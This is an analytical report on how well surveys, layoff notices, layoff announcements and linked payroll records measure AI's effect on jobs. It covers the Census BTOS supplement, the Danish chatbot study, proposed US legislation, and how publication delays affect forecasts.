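The AI supplement to the BTOS ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10 percent of the sample. The bureau asked them how AI had affected their total employment in the last six months, and they could answer "increased", "decreased" or "did not change". The bureau offered a "do not know" option for several neighbouring questions but not for this one, so a respondent who was unsure probably chose "did not change".

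A separate question asked whether the business had used AI to perform a task previously done by an employee, to supplement or enhance an employee's task, or to introduce a new task. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

The percentages have different denominators, and the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists them for most questions. Only businesses that used AI answered the questions on employment and tasks. The last column below gives a rough share of all firms, calculated by multiplying each result by the 18 percent of firms that used AI.

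| National result | Share | Denominator | Rough share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment did not change | over 95% | AI-using firms | 17% |
| Total employment decreased | 2% | AI-using firms | 0.4% |
| AI supplemented an employee's task | 44% | AI-using firms | 8% |
| AI introduced a new task | 11% | AI-using firms | 2% |
| AI performed an employee's task | 10% | AI-using firms | 1.8% |
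| None of these three task effects | 51.5% | AI-using firms | 9% |
| AI took over only a small number of tasks | 71% | Firms where AI performed employees' tasks | 1.3% |

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives the 2 percent as a share of "firms", but the figure must refer to AI-using firms, because 2 percent of all firms would be about 11 percent of AI users, and fewer than 5 percent of users reported any change. Goldschlag reports that the users reporting a change were split about evenly between increases and decreases.

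The same paper states that 66 percent of users rely on AI solely to augment tasks. That appears to be a share of the 48.5 percent of AI-using firms that reported at least one of the three task effects, which makes the augmentation-only group about 32 percent of AI users. It can't be a share of all AI-using firms, because only 44 percent of them reported any augmentation.

Firms reported using AI to replace employees' tasks much more often than they reported cutting jobs because of it. Even if every firm with AI-related job cuts had also handed employees' tasks to AI, about four-fifths of the firms that handed over tasks would still have reported no such cuts. Firms also used AI to replace existing software or equipment (16 percent) more often than to replace an employee's task.

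Firms that used AI in more business functions, or had invested more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to report a decrease. After accounting for this, the researchers found no significant link between employees' use of AI in their own tasks and job cuts. Reported losses could therefore become more common as firms build AI into more of their operations. But the correlation could also arise because firms that were already restructuring adopted AI more widely.

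### What executives report and expect

The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues covers a longer period and includes firms that do not use AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked executives in four countries how AI had affected the number of employees at their firms over the previous three years. More than 90 percent reported no effect. The share was 95 percent in Germany, 89 percent in both the United States and Britain, and 81 percent in Australia.

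In the United States, 11 percent of firms reported some effect and 78 percent used AI. If only firms using AI reported effects, about 14 percent of them did, compared with fewer than 5 percent in the BTOS. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the executives were looking back over a period six times as long and their answers are weighted by employment.

Sixty-three percent of firms in the four countries expect AI to have no effect on employment over the next three years. Goldschlag gives a range of 39 to 42 percent for employment and productivity, apparently for US firms alone. Using 40 percent as the four-country figure would greatly overstate how many firms expect a change.

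Across the four countries, 18 percent of firms expect AI to reduce employment by less than 5 percent, and 8 percent expect a larger reduction. The remaining 11 percent expect an increase. To calculate an average, Yotzov and colleagues count a small effect as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent. If all the increases were small, the average would be

0.18 × (−2.5) + 0.08 × (−7.5) + 0.11 × 2.5 ≈ −0.8 percent,

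close to the published −0.7 percent, which they equate to 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. The result is sensitive to the value for large reductions, because that category has no upper limit. If those firms cut 15 percent of their jobs on average instead of 7.5, the result would be about −1.4 percent. A firm planning to halve its workforce gives the same answer as one planning to cut 6 percent.

US workers who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent, while US executives expected a fall of 1.2 percent. The fall that British executives expected grew from 0.8 to 1.4 percent during 2025.

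Yotzov and colleagues show that executives who forecast faster employment growth for the coming year tend to see faster growth. That is evidence that executives know their own firms, but it does not test their estimates of AI's effect, which nobody observes separately. The team plans to repeat the survey every six months and add four more countries, according to its June 2026 presentation. By early 2029, researchers could compare executives' reports on the previous three years with what executives expect now.

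### Counting firms is not counting jobs

The BTOS records only the direction of a change, so equal numbers of increases and decreases are weak evidence about the net effect on jobs. Suppose 20 firms that use AI report an increase and 20 report a decrease. Each of the growing firms adds two jobs, for a gain of 40. Nineteen of the shrinking firms lose two jobs each, and the other, a bank, cuts 1,500. The survey shows an even split, but the firms have lost 1,498 jobs on balance. The survey result would be the same if the bank had added 1,500 jobs and one of the growing firms had cut two.

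Employment weighting would show that a large employer was among the firms reporting a decrease, but not whether that employer, say a bank, cut 15 jobs or 1,500. To measure the size of the cut, an agency has to ask employers for the number of jobs.

Surveys that ask employers only about layoffs would miss most of the changes they make to their workforces because of AI. In a New York Fed survey from August 2025, 1 percent of service firms that used AI reported laying people off because of it in the previous six months, while 12 percent had hired fewer people and 11 percent had hired more, according to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected job reductions how they would make them. The firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

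### Job losses that no employer reports

An employer can report a vacancy it chose not to fill, but may not think of it as a change in employment. Suppose an insurer with 500 staff would have grown to 550 without AI but instead stays at 500. AI has left it with 50 fewer staff than it would have had, but the insurer would naturally answer that its employment "did not change".

Some losses also occur at firms that do not use AI. For example, a translation agency that uses AI to halve its prices might win enough customers from three rivals to grow from 20 staff to 25, while the rivals cut 30 jobs between them. The agency would report that AI increased its employment. If the rivals do not use AI, the Census Bureau does not ask them about AI's effect on employment, and if they have to explain the layoffs, they will probably cite lost business. The survey would then show AI adding jobs, although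 the industry had a net loss of 25.

An employer's report also leaves out cuts at its suppliers. Stevens's *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), which uses Ramp's payment data, found that firms that relied more on online freelance marketplaces spent less on them as they spent more on AI. These firms' own headcounts may not have changed, and the freelancers have no employer to report the lost work. Stevens also cites research that found demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for skills that complement AI, such as machine-learning programming, held steady or grew.

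Employers' answers also leave out some job gains. Executives at existing firms cannot report jobs at companies that have not opened yet, and a builder who hires electricians for a data centre may not think of those jobs as an effect of AI. So it is unclear whether a complete count would be more negative than the employers' answers.

### Layoff notices and public announcements

Employers may have more reason to distort their answers when they explain a layoff in public. New York requires employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state to give notice of many large layoffs. Since March 2025, the state's form has asked whether technological innovation or automation was a reason, and employers who say yes must name the technology, such as AI. As of early 2026, no employer had answered yes, although Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among those that had filed notices.

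An employer gains nothing by ticking the box and risks bad publicity and questions from politicians. Many employers may also have honestly attributed their layoffs to other causes. The form also misses small cuts and unfilled vacancies, because neither requires a notice. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a Senate bill introduced in December 2025, would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). New York's experience suggests that a box on a layoff notice would produce a figure close to zero regardless of AI's actual effect on jobs.

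The best-known count of announced cuts is much higher. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up from 43,994 in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21 percent of all announced cuts.

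A jump from at most about 1,300 to 21,000 in a month is too large to reflect a sudden change in what AI can do. It more likely reflects the timing of a few big announcements. Some of the plans run for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, recently announced that it would use automation to cut its supply-chain workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Forecasters should therefore not expect cuts announced in November to show up in the November or December employment figures.

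The AI share of announced cuts has risen partly because other cuts have fallen. Cuts attributed to AI grew by 160 percent from the same months of 2025, while total announced cuts fell by 41 percent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). These figures imply that AI's share was about 5 percent a year earlier. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have made up about 12 percent of the total instead of 21 percent.

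Companies can have good reasons to blame AI publicly for job cuts. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that its sales are weak or it hired too many people, and a company that sells AI can present its own layoffs as proof that the product works. But customers and staff may resent being told that software is replacing people, so some companies will cite "restructuring" instead. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour market data company Lightcast say that an employer's plan must specify the work AI changes. Counting only announcements that do so would be a stricter measure, but it would still include plans that companies may never carry out.

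Even with these incentives to exaggerate, employers have blamed AI for only 214,218 job cuts since Challenger began tracking it in 2023, while US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. That total is also less than a tenth of the 2.2 million lost jobs at the low end of the range that Meng and Chen could not rule out. Since most employers never announce their layoffs, and much of the adjustment happens through hiring, the Challenger count is neither an upper nor a lower limit on AI's effect.

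A confidential survey avoids much of this problem because investors, customers and politicians never see individual answers. Answers to the BTOS may therefore be more candid than either source, but they are brief. Respondents spend an average of about nine minutes on the entire questionnaire, and they may not be the people who decided on the cuts.

### Adding AI to the monthly job openings survey

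In spring 2026 nine senators from both parties, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, wrote to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Department of Labor and the Census Bureau asking for better data on AI and jobs. Among other things, they suggested adding a question to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which employers report their job openings, hires, quits, layoffs and other separations every month. Businesses would report how many hires, job postings and layoffs were "directly related to the business' use of AI".

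Goldschlag supports the idea mainly because JOLTS already collects numbers. An employer that reports 40 layoffs could add that 10 were due to AI, whereas the BTOS would record only "decreased". A simpler question about whether the business uses AI would also be valuable, because the bureau could then publish hiring and layoff rates for users and non-users without asking employers to judge the cause.

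In its post on federal surveys, the Foundation for American Innovation argues that the government should give JOLTS a lower priority because the survey measures total labour demand and is a poor place to collect details about workers. Extra questions would burden businesses and could reduce response rates, and only about 7,000 to 8,000 complete the survey each month. The foundation would rather have states add occupation and hours to the wage records employers already file for unemployment insurance.

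The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. The foundation mostly objects to another suggestion in the senators' letter, which is to ask for the occupations and wages of people who join or leave a firm. Goldschlag also rejects occupation questions in JOLTS and prefers administrative records. Adding two numbers to the form would burden employers much less, and wage records do not contain an employer's reason for a layoff.

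The sample size is a problem for either kind of question. Suppose 7,500 businesses respond, a quarter use AI, and 2 percent of those users reduce employment because of it over six months, as in the BTOS. If the reductions are spread evenly, about six businesses would report one in any month:

7,500 × 0.25 × 0.02 ÷ 6 ≈ 6.

With so few reports, random variation alone gives the number of businesses a margin of error of about 80 percent, and one large layoff could account for most of the estimated number of jobs. JOLTS includes more large employers than the BTOS, which would help somewhat. A full year would provide about 75 reports and reduce the margin to about 23 percent, so yearly figures might be useful even if monthly ones were not.

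### Mandatory reports

Hawley and Warner had already proposed compulsory reporting in the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced in November 2025. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained substantially because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled for that reason. The department could extend the requirement to some private companies by regulation, and would publish the results. The bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labour and, like the Workforce Transparency Act, will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

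Of these proposals, this one comes closest to measuring jobs rather than firms, and it is the only one that explicitly counts positions left unfilled. A legal duty to report would also reduce the nonresponse that weakens the BTOS. But employers would still decide what "substantially" means. If a company cuts 100 jobs because sales fell and AI could take over some of the work, it could defensibly report 100, 30 or none. A company that expected criticism would have reason to report the lowest number. At a July 2026 Senate hearing on AI and the workforce, reported by Roll Call, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center urged Congress to create standard definitions so that measurements would be comparable.

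### Why the answers get worse with time

When a company with 100 customer service staff installs a chatbot and cuts 10 jobs a month later, its managers can connect the two events. Four years later it may have 60 staff, after merging two departments, closing an office and redesigning its products around the chatbot. Nobody at the company can then say with confidence how many staff it would have had without AI, just as a bank today couldn't say how many clerks it would need without spreadsheets.

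New companies have this problem from the start. A firm that opens with eight employees and AI agents might have needed 20 employees ten years earlier, but it never employed the other 12, so it has no decrease in staff to report and no task that AI took over from an employee.

The BTOS question also misses some changes because it covers only the last six months. If AI permanently reduces a firm's workforce by 10 percent in the spring, a survey the following spring should record no change. The Census Bureau can add up the changes only if its surveys cover every period. It ran its first AI supplement from December 2023 to February 2024 and began the second in November 2025, so neither covers changes between March 2024 and mid-May 2025. Goldschlag recommends running the supplement every year, but with a six-month question that would leave half of each year uncovered. To cover the full year, the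 bureau would have to ask about the last twelve months or run the supplement twice a year.

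## Linking surveys to payroll and tax records

Employers often cannot judge how AI has changed their headcount, but most can say whether they use it. Many researchers therefore want statistical agencies to ask firms about AI use and take the employment figures from payroll records. An agency would match surveyed firms to linked employer-employee data, which join each worker's earnings history to the firm that paid them. It would then compare hiring, departures and pay at firms that use AI with those at similar firms that do not. Goldschlag recommends doing this with the BTOS and the Annual Business Survey. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a US think tank, made a similar request at the July 2026 Senate hearing that Roll Call covered.

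### One firm and one worker

Lakeside, a hypothetical insurance broker in Ohio with 80 employees, reports using AI in the January 2026 Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Census Bureau drew Lakeside from its business register, so it can look up the employer number the firm uses to file wage reports with the state. Those reports list each employee's Social Security number and pay for the quarter.

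Dana, who is 24, earned $13,000 at Lakeside in every quarter of 2025. The report for the first quarter of 2026 shows $6,000, and the second-quarter report does not list Dana. A car dealer in Indiana reports paying $11,500 to the same Social Security number that quarter. The bureau, which gets Dana's age from Social Security records, can now record that a 24-year-old left a firm that uses AI, moved to another industry and took a pay cut of about 12 percent. It cannot tell whether Dana resigned or was dismissed. Most states' records also omit hours, so the $6,000 could mean a shorter working week or a departure in February.

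The comparison needs many such firms. If AI-using firms hired 10 people under 25 per 100 employees in the year before the survey and 7 in the year after, while similar firms without AI went from 10 to 9, the estimate is

(7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2 hires per 100 employees.

No manager had to decide which of those hires AI prevented, and the estimate includes vacancies that firms quietly left unfilled.

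The AI supplement to the BTOS had about 117,000 respondents. At a use rate of 18 percent, roughly 21,000 of them used AI, enough for national estimates. But only about 2,600 respondents had 250 or more employees, and perhaps 770 of those used AI. Dividing them by state and industry would leave many groups too small to publish. Linking would not raise the survey's low response rate, but it would help the bureau judge how much nonresponse affects the results. Wage records also cover the firms that did not answer, so the bureau could check whether they had been hiring at the same pace as those that did.

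### American wage records

Nearly all US employers file quarterly wage records with their state's unemployment insurance agency. The states share these records with the Census Bureau under individual agreements, and the bureau combines them in its Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) programme. It uses the combined data to publish the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover employment, hires, departures and earnings by industry, area, age and other characteristics. The bureau also holds the BTOS data, so it would not need another federal agency's records to link the BTOS to the LEHD data.

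*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, shows that the indicators can reveal a lot without a link to a survey. Tucker (2026) sorted industry-state combinations by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, hiring of workers aged 22 to 24 fell soon after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. This drop was the main cause of the 12 percent decline in their employment. Tucker found no evidence that interest rates could explain how fast hiring fell.

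The study relies on exposure scores, so it cannot show whether the firms that cut hiring were the ones using AI. Linking the data to the BTOS could show this. The LEHD data also do not record workers' occupations, so even a linked study could find that insurers using AI employ fewer young people without showing whether the missing workers are claims clerks or software developers.

### How late the records arrive

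Goldschlag puts the delay at about three quarters (nine months) for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, while Beech gives four to six months for the LEHD data. Neither specifies the starting point. The two figures roughly agree if Goldschlag counts from the beginning of a quarter and Beech from its end, because four to six months after a quarter ends is seven to nine months after it began.

Departures take longer to identify, because the bureau learns that Dana left in the first quarter only when the second-quarter report arrives. A study of firms that answered the AI supplement, which closed in February 2026, would need records through September to cover the next two full quarters. Based on Beech's figures, those records would appear between late January and late March 2027, and matching and analysis would take more time.

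Goldschlag suggests speeding this up with the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of nearly all hires and unemployment insurance claims. Employers must report a new hire to their state within 20 days, and states forward the reports at least twice a month. Since the fall in young people's employment seems to come mainly from reduced hiring, the directory could give an earlier signal than wage records. It would need the same occupation field to show which jobs were affected.

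### Two ways to add occupations

Americans write their occupation on Form 1040, the income tax return. Goldschlag cites a 2024 paper in which Bryant and colleagues combined these entries with answers to a large Census Bureau survey to build an occupational database. The bureau could match occupation codes from such a database to the LEHD data person by person. Employers would not have to report anything extra, and returns from before 2022 could provide a pre-ChatGPT baseline.

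The difficulties are mostly legal and technical. The bureau would need approval to use the tax data for this purpose, and staff would have to interpret vague entries such as "manager" or "consultant". A tax return also lists only one occupation a year, so if Dana writes "car sales" on the 2026 return, the bureau could wrongly assign that occupation to Dana's weeks at Lakeside. Beech adds that tax data can take a year or more to be ready for research.

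Alternatively, employers could report occupations in the wage records they already file. Washington state requires this, and Beech notes that a growing number of states have added details such as job titles, hours or work locations. These enhanced wage records would link an occupation to a particular job in a particular quarter. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that, for many detailed occupations, they would also provide samples orders of magnitude larger than those from monthly surveys. Data on hours would also explain Dana's $6,000.

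Employers would bear more of the cost, because they would have to translate payroll titles such as "Associate II" into standard occupation codes. The foundation suggests that language models could help, but firms may still code the same job differently, and so may states. The federal government has little direct control over state wage records, but it could require the new fields by law, pay for states to modernise their systems or write standards for states to adopt. A House Appropriations Committee draft for the 2027 fiscal year recommends that the Department of Labor develop common data standards.

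Tax returns seem to be the better source for studying changes since 2022, because a state that starts collecting occupations in its wage records in 2027 cannot recover them for earlier years. The enhanced wage records would be more accurate from then on. The bureau could use both and compare them for the same workers to find coding errors.

### Denmark's linked survey

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, have already linked a survey of AI use to employment records in Denmark. They worked with the country's statistical office to survey workers about AI chatbots in late 2023 and late 2024. Each time they invited 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and about 25,000 gave complete answers. The 2024 respondents came from 7,000 workplaces.

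The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time: teachers, journalists, software developers, accountants, financial advisers, office clerks, lawyers and other legal staff, and workers in marketing, human resources, customer support and IT support. Humlum and Vestergaard selected workplaces at random and invited everyone there in the relevant occupation. Statistics Denmark then used personal identity numbers to match respondents to monthly records of earnings, hours, occupation and industry, which go back to 2008. The US wage records are quarterly and mostly lack hours and occupation.

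About 43 percent of workers had employers that encouraged chatbot use, and 6 percent had employers that prohibited it. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged it earned about 9 percent more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. The registers show that this gap already existed before ChatGPT, so researchers with a survey but no earlier records could have mistaken it for a benefit of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard then compared changes since November 2022.

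| Outcome | Groups compared | Estimated difference in change | Confidence interval excludes effects above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Chatbot users and non-users | About zero | 2% |
| Total hours worked | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and others | About zero | 2% |
| Early-career workers' share of staff | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and others | About zero | a third of a percentage point |
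| Monthly job creation and destruction | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and others | About zero | 0.5% of employment |

The limits on earnings and hours are tight. The one on job creation and destruction is looser than it looks, since half a percent a month could add up to 6 percent in a year. For early-career workers, Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that if every encouraging workplace had seen the largest decline the data allow, the overall early-career share would have fallen by

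0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points.

The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, from about 8 percent. They conclude that chatbot adoption explains at most a small fraction of this fall, but 0.14 points is nearly a quarter of it. Meng and Chen calculate that the Danish results still do not rule out job losses equal to 34 to 36 percent of the working time that chatbots saved, if only young workers lost jobs and additional users saved as much time as existing ones.

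Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. By December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation had risen, relative to those of non-users, by about 4 percent of a full-time job since before ChatGPT. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But the survey could reach only people working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so this comparison leaves out anyone whom AI had already pushed out of them. Humlum and Vestergaard partly make up for this by following everyone who worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left. These workers' hours changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't.

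The size of the effects the study rules out differs between versions. It first circulated as "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports from that version that the data exclude effects above about 1 percent. The March 2026 version gives 2 percent. The National Bureau of Economic Research lists the new text under its old number as Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), so a citation dated 2025 could refer to either version. Both versions cover early chatbots. The employment records end in December 2024, before companies used AI agents widely, and provide little evidence about the effects of AI in 2026.

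### What linking does not solve

Firms choose whether and when to adopt AI, and some may adopt it because they are already growing or restructuring. For example, employment at adopting firms might grow 4 percent a year before adoption and 3 percent afterwards, while employment at other firms grows 2 percent throughout. Comparing growth rates after adoption would suggest that AI raised job growth by one percentage point, while comparing changes in growth rates would suggest that AI lowered it by one point. Both estimates would be wrong if fast-growing firms would have slowed down anyway. In Denmark, firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3 percent of the differences in encouragement to use AI within occupations. This is reassuring, but firms may also differ in ways the registers do not record, such as ambition or the quality of management.

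The date of adoption is also uncertain. A firm that reports AI use in January may have started the week before or three years earlier. The BTOS contacts each firm four or five times in a year, so if a firm answers every time and switches from no to yes, the bureau could date its adoption to within about three months.

Unaffected firms become harder to find as AI spreads. In finance and some other sectors, at least half of very large firms already used AI last winter, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Once 95 of 100 large banks use it, the other five are probably too unusual to serve as a comparison. Workers also use AI without their employer's involvement. In Danish workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, 41 percent of workers in the surveyed occupations had used one for work, against 76 percent where the employer only encouraged it. If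 chatbots cut hours by 4 percent in a workplace where everyone used them, and by proportionally less elsewhere, comparing these two groups would show a fall of only

(0.76 − 0.41) × 4 = 1.4 percent,

which the Danish data could not exclude. Comparing heavy with light users would help, but the BTOS does not measure how much a firm uses AI.

The comparison misses effects on firms that do not use AI, such as when a firm with AI takes customers from its rivals. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept" and argue that it is small in Denmark. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20 percent of all hours and earnings, and 99.5 percent of non-users reported no effect on their pay. They also use a market model in which adopters affect other firms only if the adopters' own pay or employment changes, and neither changed. These are good reasons to doubt a large effect on pay, but they are weaker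 on hiring, because a firm can stop recruiting juniors in anticipation of AI before it adopts any. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would push the estimate towards zero. Early-career jobs fell at Danish workplaces both with and without encouragement to use AI, which is equally consistent with such a hiring freeze and with a cause unrelated to AI.

Wage records also omit independent contractors, including workers whom employers have misclassified. Beech points out that businesses' reports of payments to contractors do reach the tax authority, but with the usual delay of a year or more. Palagashvili asked the Senate for a faster measure of new one-person businesses. Job losses abroad are harder to track. If Lakeside replaces a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, neither American wage records nor US tax returns will show the lost jobs.

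### Two bills on AI and work statistics

Two bills in Congress would expand official data on AI and work, but neither, as introduced, requires agencies to link individual firms' answers to wage records. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, comes closest. It would have the Census Bureau ask in the BTOS about AI adoption and related changes in hiring, departures, job openings and demand for occupations, and publish the results every quarter for ten years. The Departments of Labor and Commerce would "overlay" industry-level BTOS data with employment statistics in a yearly report. This could show that hiring fell in an industry where AI use rose, but not whether it fell at the firms that use AI.

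The bill would also give an explicit legal basis to several existing surveys, including the monthly job openings survey, a survey of how people spend their time and the surveys that follow the same people for years. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026) that these surveys are vulnerable without one. The bill would require job openings data by occupation, which Goldschlag and the Foundation for American Innovation both think the survey is badly suited to provide. It authorises "such sums as may be necessary" without naming an amount. Kelly introduced the bill on 10 June 2026 with two Republican co-sponsors, and it went to the Senate committee responsible for labour.

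The U.S. House of Representatives' much shorter *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), or AWARE Act, would add AI use to the subjects on which the Bureau of Labor Statistics must collect "full and complete statistics", starting within 18 months of becoming law. The version Tim Walberg introduced on 22 June names no survey or method. It mentions AI's effects on hiring, hours and wages in its findings but not among the new duties. A House committee amended the bill and approved it three days later by 19 votes to 14, with one Democrat in favour, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*. In August, Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed that vote as the latest step.

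Both bills have the same deadline as the Workforce Transparency Act, early January 2027. If the AWARE Act became law in December 2026, the bureau would have 18 months, until June 2028, to begin collecting data.

### Asking the same workers again

Agencies can also start by surveying workers, as the Danish study did. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding three monthly questions and a yearly supplement to the Current Population Survey. The supplement would ask how many more hours a week people would need to do the same work without generative AI, whether their immediate team has grown or shrunk because of it, and why non-users do not use it. It would also distinguish chatbots from systems that carry out multi-step projects on their own, which the BTOS does not do. Matching the answers to wage records would give the United States something like the Danish data, although the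 survey's small sample would limit results for individual occupations.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics will start interviewing a new group of young people in 2027 for its National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same individuals for decades. The foundation wants the first round to cover how often they use generative AI for work or school, what their employer or school thinks of it, and whether it has changed their tasks. Researchers could then compare the later careers of people who started out with different AI habits. The results might not apply to older generations, and young people who start using AI early probably differ from others in ways that also affect their pay.

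The draft questions need some work. One question asks how generative AI will affect the respondent's job prospects. Students can answer "no effect", but people with jobs can choose only "improve them", "worsen them" or "don't know", so the two groups' answers would not be comparable. The bureau is testing the questionnaire this year, so it has little time to fix such problems before the first interviews.

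## How the figures would serve a forecast

A forecaster can use a statistical series as an early sign of a future event, as a check on an earlier forecast, or as the source that settles a forecasting question. A series that suits one use may be useless for another.

An early sign has to move before the outcome does, but it need not measure the outcome exactly. US spending on data centre construction is a crude guide to computing capacity, but it rises a year or two before companies install the chips. Hiring of people under 25 may be an early sign of changes in employment, because employers who need fewer staff often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Firms' plans to use AI are another possible early sign. For training compute, the best early sign would be the notices that developers send to the EU's AI Office, sometimes before a run has finished, but the office keeps them confidential.

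Data used to check a forecast must measure the same quantity as the forecast, but they can be published late. The Bloomberg story compared employment in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 18 example occupations with the national total, using figures for May 2025. Those figures came out on 15 May 2026, a year and a half after the bureau listed the occupations. Linked wage records and the occupational survey of employers are suitable for checking forecasts.

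A source used to resolve a forecasting question needs a fixed definition and a dependable publication date. A steady bias matters less, because even if the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) misses a third of the firms that use AI, it can still resolve a question about the figure the BTOS will publish. China's token count is riskier to use, because a question about "China's daily token use" in June 2026 would have two very different answers unless it specified the publisher.

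### What a delay costs

If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, a figure that is *t* years old is too low by a factor of *g*<sup>*t*</sup>. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year in frontier training compute, a figure nine months old is too low by

5<sup>0.75</sup> ≈ 3.3,

and one two years old by 5<sup>2</sup> = 25. If the largest run today took 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the older figure would show 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

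The share of firms using AI changes far more slowly. It rose from about 18 percent in early February 2026 to 25 percent nine months later, so the February figure was by then too low by a factor of 1.4. Total employment changes even more slowly. It grew by 0.8 percent in the year to May 2025, and a nine-month-old total would normally be off by less than 1 percent.

A forecaster can bring an old compute figure up to date by multiplying it by the expected growth. If compute grows between fourfold and sixfold a year, the right multiplier for nine months is between 2.8 and 3.8, a tolerable range, but for two years it is between 16 and 36. This correction assumes that the trend has continued, which is often what the forecaster wants to find out. If developers stopped building larger models right after the period the figure covers, a nine-month update would be 3.3 times too high. If growth sped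 up to tenfold a year, it would be too low by a factor of 1.7.

The table counts each delay from the end of the period covered. None of these sources measures training compute, so the last column shows how far a training compute figure would have fallen behind if it were published on the same timetable. The date for the monthly jobs report comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

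| Source | Period covered | Published | Delay | Growth at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | 22 October 2026 | 18 days | 1.1 times |
| Monthly jobs report | Mid-August 2026 | 4 September 2026 | About 3 weeks | 1.1 times |
| Linked US wage records | One quarter | – | 4–6 months | 1.7–2.2 times |
| Irish data centre electricity | 2025 | July 2026 | 6–7 months | 2.2–2.6 times |
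| US employment projections (base year) | 2025 | 27 August 2026 | 8 months | 2.9 times |
| Occupational survey of employers | May 2025 | 15 May 2026 | 12 months | 5 times |
| Planned US figures on firms' AI spending | 2025 | Second half of 2027 at the earliest | At least 18 months | At least 11 times |
| Annual Business Survey, AI questions | 2020–2022 | Autumn 2024 | About 21 months | About 17 times |

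A yearly figure also keeps ageing until the next one replaces it. A figure that is nine months old when published is 21 months old just before the next release, and by then the factor has grown from 3.3 to 17. An agency that wanted to track training compute would gain more from asking a handful of developers every quarter than from a fuller yearly survey.

### Firms' plans and what followed

The BTOS asks firms whether they expect to use AI during the next six months, so economists can compare plans with later use. Highfill and Samuels made this comparison for 2023 to 2026 in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. They describe a learning curve in which adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and most recently close to plan.

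| Plans stated | What firms expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | Use to grow by over a quarter in six months | It grew by 14 percent |
| February 2024 | 6.6 percent by early autumn | About 5.7 percent in September |
| Early 2025 | About 9 percent within six months | In line with plans by the end of June |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 20 percent within six months | Just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026 |

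The figures for 2023 and late 2025 come from TechInformed's account of the paper. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, a Census Bureau working paper, gives the expectation of February 2024. The early 2025 comparison is from Allen, whose growth figures also imply the rate for September 2024.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' predictions came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by about the same amount, because the use rate rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about 2 points every six months. Firms' plans from late 2025, when about 18 percent of firms were using AI, did better than a no-change forecast and predicted roughly two-thirds of the rise that followed.

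There are few such tests so far, because only six full half-years have passed since the question began in September 2023. The change of wording in November 2025 spoils one of them, since firms stated their plans under the old question and reported their use under the new one. The switch from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" will cause the same problem for plans stated after mid-April 2026. Accuracy also varied greatly between industries. In late 2025, firms in finance and in professional services still underestimated how fast their use would grow.

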